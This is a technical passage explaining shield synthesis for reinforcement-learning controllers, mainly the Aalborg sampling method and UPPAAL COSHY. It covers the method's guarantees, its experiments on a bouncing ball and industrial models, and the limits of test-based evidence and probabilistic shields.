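For continuous motion, Tiga requires a simplified model built by hand, which takes time and skill. Asger Horn Brorholt, Jensen, Larsen, Florian Lorber and Schilling, all then at Aalborg, automated this step in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023). They built the model from simulations and solved it as a safety game against the environment, much as Tiga does. The result is a shield, a strategy that lists the actions regarded as safe in each state and blocks the others.

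Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues introduced the term "shield" in *Shield Synthesis* (2015). They wanted to enforce a few critical rules on hardware too complex to verify in full. One of their examples is a traffic light controller where a highway crosses a farm road. The controller may contain elaborate code for optimising traffic, but the shield monitors only its inputs and outputs. It corrects the lights if both roads are about to get a green light, if either light isn't red when an emergency vehicle approaches, or if green is about to switch from one road to the other without both lights turning red in between. Otherwise, it leaves the controller's outputs unchanged.

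Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, applied the idea to reinforcement learning, where an agent tries actions and may do damage before it has learned anything. Here the shield needs a model of the environment because it has to look ahead: a car heading for a cliff must brake long before the edge. The model can be rough, but it must include everything the environment can do. Stratego's `under Safe` already restricted learning in this way, for models that Tiga could solve.

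### From cells to a shield

The 2023 method works on systems where the controller acts at fixed intervals. Between decisions, the system may move continuously, jump or behave randomly. The method divides the state space into box-shaped cells of equal size. An arrow *C* –*a*→ *C*′ means that action *a* can take at least one state in cell *C* to cell *C*′ by the next decision. In the game, the controller picks an action, and the environment picks any cell that an arrow for that action reaches from the current cell.

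Let *G*₀ be the cells that contain only safe states. The set *S* of cells from which the controller can stay safe forever is the largest set satisfying

*S* = *G*₀ ∩ {*C* | ∃*a* ∀*C*′: *C* –*a*→ *C*′ ⇒ *C*′ ∈ *S*}

A cell belongs to *S* if it is safe now and has at least one action whose arrows all end in *S*. Because *S* appears on both sides, the program finds it by elimination. It starts with *G*₀, removes every cell in which each action might lead outside the set, and repeats this until nothing changes. The most permissive shield then allows these actions in cell *C*:

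*ν*(*C*) = {*a* | ∀*C*′: *C* –*a*→ *C*′ ⇒ *C*′ ∈ *S*}

For example, a water tank might have five safe levels. Turning the pump on raises the water by one or two levels, and turning it off lowers it by one or two. No level has to be removed from the safe set, because each has at least one action that keeps the water within the five levels. The shield requires the pump to be on at levels 1 and 2 and off at levels 4 and 5, and it allows either at level 3.

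With only three safe levels, level 2 is ruled out first, because the water may leave the safe range whichever action the controller picks. Level 1 relied on pumping up to level 2 or 3, so it is ruled out next. Level 3 is ruled out for the same reason, which leaves no safe strategy.

### Exact arrows and sampled ones

Brorholt and colleagues prove that if the arrows are exact, the shield keeps the modelled system safe. Suppose the system is in a cell of *S* and the controller takes an allowed action. Because the arrows cover every state in the old cell, one of them leads to the system's new cell. All arrows for an allowed action end in *S*, so the new cell is also in *S* and has at least one allowed action. The same argument applies at every step, so the guarantee holds for runs of any length and for any controller under the shield, however badly trained.

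The theorem covers the moments when the controller acts. A violation between two decisions counts only if the model records it, for example by moving to an error state.

No algorithm can find the exact arrows for every system of this kind, so the method uses samples. It places *n* evenly spaced points along each dimension of a cell, which makes *n*^*k* points for *k* variables. From each point it simulates every action until the next decision and draws an arrow to each cell where a simulation ends. It samples random quantities in the same systematic way or uses their worst value, such as the greatest loss of speed in a bounce.

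Every arrow found this way is real if the simulator is accurate, but some may be missing. If an action is dangerous only in a small part of a cell between the sample points, the program will list it as safe for that cell. Other cells may then count as safe because they lead to this cell. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to a sampled shield, as the 2023 paper acknowledges.

The authors reply that the sampling can be made accurate and that cells make the result robust to small errors. A missed arrow changes nothing if another sample has ruled the action out or if the arrow leads to a safe cell. In one test on a bouncing ball, with three sample points per dimension, the arrows covered over 99% of 100 million random moves. That figure alone is weak support, because a two-minute game has 1,200 decisions and the missed moves could be the unsafe ones. Tests of whole runs are more informative.

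### The bouncing ball

The ball starts 7 to 10 metres above the ground and keeps 85 to 97% of its speed at each bounce. Every 0.1 seconds, a player decides whether to hit it downwards. A hit has no effect if the ball is below 4 metres. Each hit carries a penalty of 1, and the player loses if the ball almost comes to rest on the ground.

To test a shield, the team did a million runs in which an agent chose at random among the actions the shield allowed, because a trained agent might have avoided danger by itself and hardly tested the shield. They also computed a shield with JuliaReach, a symbolic tool that calculates a set containing every state the system can reach and possibly some it can't.

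| Method | Cell width | Setting | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 0.02 | 2 points per dimension | 1 min 50 s | Unsafe run found |
| Sampling | 0.02 | 4 points per dimension | 2 min 14 s | No unsafe run found |
| Sampling | 0.01 | 4 points per dimension | 19 min | No unsafe run found |
| JuliaReach | 0.01 | Time step 0.002 | 24 h 30 min | Starting state judged unsafe |
| JuliaReach | 0.01 | Time step 0.001 | 41 h 5 min | Safe by construction |

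On the same grid, sampling was about 130 times faster than the symbolic computation, and the two shields largely agreed. The gap in speed could be wider on harder systems, because the ball's motion is relatively easy for a symbolic tool. But the symbolic computation, which took 41 hours, produced a proof, and the first row shows that sampling too coarsely is a real risk.

Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, again including Jensen, built the method into UPPAAL (*UPPAAL COSHY*, 2025). An engineer now writes a query starting with `acontrol:`, followed by the safety rule and the grid, and can then use the resulting shield in Stratego's learning.

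In their demonstration, they first learned a strategy that minimised the number of hits, with no safety rule. It never hit the ball, and the ball stopped bouncing in all 10,000 test runs of 120 seconds. They then computed a shield and learned a strategy under it. This strategy averaged 34.6 hits over 100 runs, and the ball kept bouncing in all of another 10,000 runs.

Zero failures don't show that the probability of failure is zero. If each run fails with probability *q*, the chance of 10,000 clean runs is (1 − *q*)^10,000. A two-sided 99% confidence interval leaves 0.5% at each end, so the upper bound is the *q* for which this chance equals 0.005:

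*q* = 1 − 0.005^(1/10,000) ≈ 0.00053

The result is therefore compatible with one failure in about 1,900 runs, or one every 63 hours if each game lasts two minutes. For the million runs without a failure in 2023, the same formula gives a safety probability of at least 99.9995%. The 2023 paper reports 99.9999% for the ball, which would require more than five million runs without a failure.

### Shielding before or after training

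In the 2023 experiments, pre-shielding applies the shield from the start of training, while post-shielding applies it only after training has ended. Other researchers use the terms differently. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026), a pre-shield gives the agent a list of safe actions, a post-shield replaces an unsafe choice, and either can operate during training.

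The team compared the two on the ball and four other models, all in simulation. Two were versions of the walker and the cruise control from earlier work with Stratego. The other two come from industry:

- A voltage converter turns 10 volts into 15 by alternately storing energy in a coil and releasing it. The output must stay within half a volt of 15, with as little switching as possible.
- An oil pump fills a tank from which a machine draws oil in a pattern that repeats every 20 seconds, with random variations. The volume must stay between two limits and should be low to reduce wear. Once off, the pump must stay off for two seconds.

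An alternative to a shield is to penalise violations during training. The team tried penalties of 0, 10, 100 and 1,000. Higher penalties reduced violations but didn't ensure safety. In the ball model, a strategy learned with a penalty of 1,000 used about 48 hits per run and was still unsafe. Unshielded agents with low penalties had the lowest costs but broke the safety rules.

Among the shielded agents, those trained with the shield did better. In the cruise control model, where a lower cost means following the car in front more closely, the difference was large:

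| Controller | Cost | Interventions by the shield |
|---|---|---|
| Post-shielded, random choice among safe actions (baseline) | 11,371 | 13.50 |
| Post-shielded, choice that minimises interventions | 11,791 | 11.43 |
| Post-shielded, choice that minimises cost | 10,768 | 17.43 |
| Post-shielded, choice the agent ranks highest | 11,493 | 14.55 |
| Pre-shielded | 6,912 | Not applicable |

Pre-shielding, in which the agent trains with the shield in place, reduced the baseline cost by 39%, whereas choosing better replacement actions reduced it by at most 5%. An agent that trains without the shield may build its plan around actions that the shield later blocks.

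The drawback of pre-shielding is that the agent may not learn what is dangerous. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play a two-player version of the game Snake. Shielded agents did better during training, but in most experiments their final strategies, when used without the shield, were less safe than those of agents trained without one. The shield therefore has to stay in place after training, and the finished controller needs room to store it.

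### Fitting a shield on a small device

Coshy's grid for the ball divides velocity into 1,300 intervals and height into 550, and has two values for whether the ball is in play or has stopped, which gives 1,430,000 cells in total. At two bits per cell, one for each action, a plain table would take about 360 kilobytes, which is too much for many of the small chips that run pumps and motors.

Most neighbouring cells allow the same actions, so Coshy includes an algorithm that merges them into larger boxes. It starts from one cell and extends the box in one direction after another, as long as all cells in the box allow the same actions, the box does not overlap a finished one, and it does not leave a remainder of another region that would need more than one box.

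The algorithm stores the result as a decision tree. To look up a state, the controller checks a series of conditions, such as whether the velocity is below 3, until it reaches a list of allowed actions. For the ball, merging took 53 seconds and reduced the 1,430,000 cells to 2,972 regions. For the converter, it reduced 136,800 cells to 571 regions. The algorithm doesn't always find the smallest tree, but the tree it finds allows exactly the same actions as the table, so it is just as safe.

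Merging happens after the program has computed the full grid, so it doesn't reduce the computation needed. Halving the cell width doubles the number of cells in every dimension, giving four times as many cells for two variables and 64 times as many for six. The number of sample points per cell also grows exponentially with the number of variables. In the 2023 experiments, the oil pump, which has the most dimensions, took up to 5 hours and 23 minutes.

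Larger cells don't always work, because they can mix safe and unsafe behaviour so much that elimination removes every cell. Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues changed the variables instead in *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (2024), which Jensen did not co-author. They replaced the ball's height with its energy and kept its velocity. Energy stays constant while the ball is in the air, so the cell boundaries follow its motion. This shrank the grid from 520,000 cells to 650, and the computation took 1.3 seconds. They compare this with the 19 minutes from 2023, but that run used a finer grid of 3.6 million cells. The approach depends on finding suitable variables, which took knowledge of physics for the ball and some experimenting for a pole balanced on a cart.

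Könighofer and colleagues avoid the full grid by checking states while the agent is running, and only those it could soon reach. Their method can't guarantee that the check finishes before the next decision, so it suits systems that can safely wait.

### What the tests can miss

The evidence for a shield, whether a proof or a set of test runs, holds only for the model, as Tiga's guarantee does. Brorholt and colleagues consider it realistic to assume a model, since engineers can usually derive one from physics and represent what they don't know as randomness. Pranger and Könighofer, however, write that shielding has seen little use in reinforcement learning, partly because building a model takes so much effort and expertise, and partly because convenient tools are lacking.

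Coshy also lets the engineer leave variables out of the grid to save time. It then fixes each omitted variable at its initial value, so omitting one that affects safety can produce an unsafe shield.

Sampling is especially likely to miss rare events. For the 2023 experiments, the team worked out by hand how to cover the random outcomes of each model. Automating this proved difficult, so Coshy draws random outcomes and lets the user set the number of draws. With the 20 draws used for the converter, an outcome with a 1% probability has an 82% chance of never appearing from a given sample point. Other points in the cell provide more chances to observe it, but both the construction of the shield and the test runs can still miss a rare and dangerous outcome.

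The converter results also show that a test without failures can't replace the proof. On the coarsest grid, two sample points per dimension produced a shield that passed a million runs. With three or four points, the program found more arrows and no safe strategy from the starting state. The first shield existed only because arrows were missing. It may still be safe in practice, since a coarse grid exaggerates the danger, but the theorem can't be used to prove any shield on that grid safe.

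The statistical bound also covers only runs of the tested length. If a failure were equally likely in every two minutes of continuous play, a rate of 0.00053 would give a 32% chance of failure within a day. The true rate may be far lower, but the 10,000 runs can't show that. The bound also applies only to the tested controller. A cruise controller that has learned to follow closely could spend more time at the edge of the safe region than a random one, so a test without failures on the random controller doesn't establish the same bound for the learned one.

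### Shields that accept some risk

Brorholt and colleagues' shield ignores how likely an outcome is. If the program finds that an action can lead to an unsafe cell, it blocks the action, even if the chance is one in a billion. In a system where nearly every action carries some risk, such a shield may block nearly all of them. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, proposed comparing each action's risk with the lowest risk available in that state, and blocking the action only if its risk is too far above that minimum.

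Shields that allow some risk can be used where perfect safety is impossible, but many small risks can add up to a large one. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove that no shield can both enforce a limit on total risk and leave alone every agent that stays within it. Suppose an agent is equally likely to start in either of two states, each state offers a safe action and a fatal one, and the acceptable risk is 50%. An agent that takes the fatal action only in the first state stays within the limit, and so does one that takes it only in the second. A shield that leaves both agents alone must allow the fatal action in both states, so a third agent can take it every time, which raises the risk to 100%.

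*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) also relaxes the need for a full model. It assumes that the possible transitions are known but their probabilities are not. The team included Larsen and Schilling but not Jensen. Their program estimates the probabilities during training and updates the shield every 1,000 episodes. By default, the shield normally allows only actions that keep the estimated risk over the next 100 steps to at most 5%.

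They tested it in five small simulated environments. In one, the agent chooses between a safe road and a riskier, more rewarding one to follow for 100 steps. The final strategy was unsafe in 0.0% of episodes with the shield and 40.1% without. In another, where the agent collects rewards near a gravity well, the figures were 3.9% and 99.2%. The shield also lowered the average reward, from 9.57 to 5.12 on the roads and from 30.35 to 8.27 near the well.

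The shield did less well in a task where an aircraft must avoid another plane that changes altitude at random, and 8.3% of episodes were still unsafe. The agent had found a mediocre route early, and the shield kept it there because the program had too little data on the alternatives. The results also depended on how far ahead the shield looked. On the two roads, looking 75 steps ahead instead of 100 left the failure rate at 40.1%, the same as with no shield.
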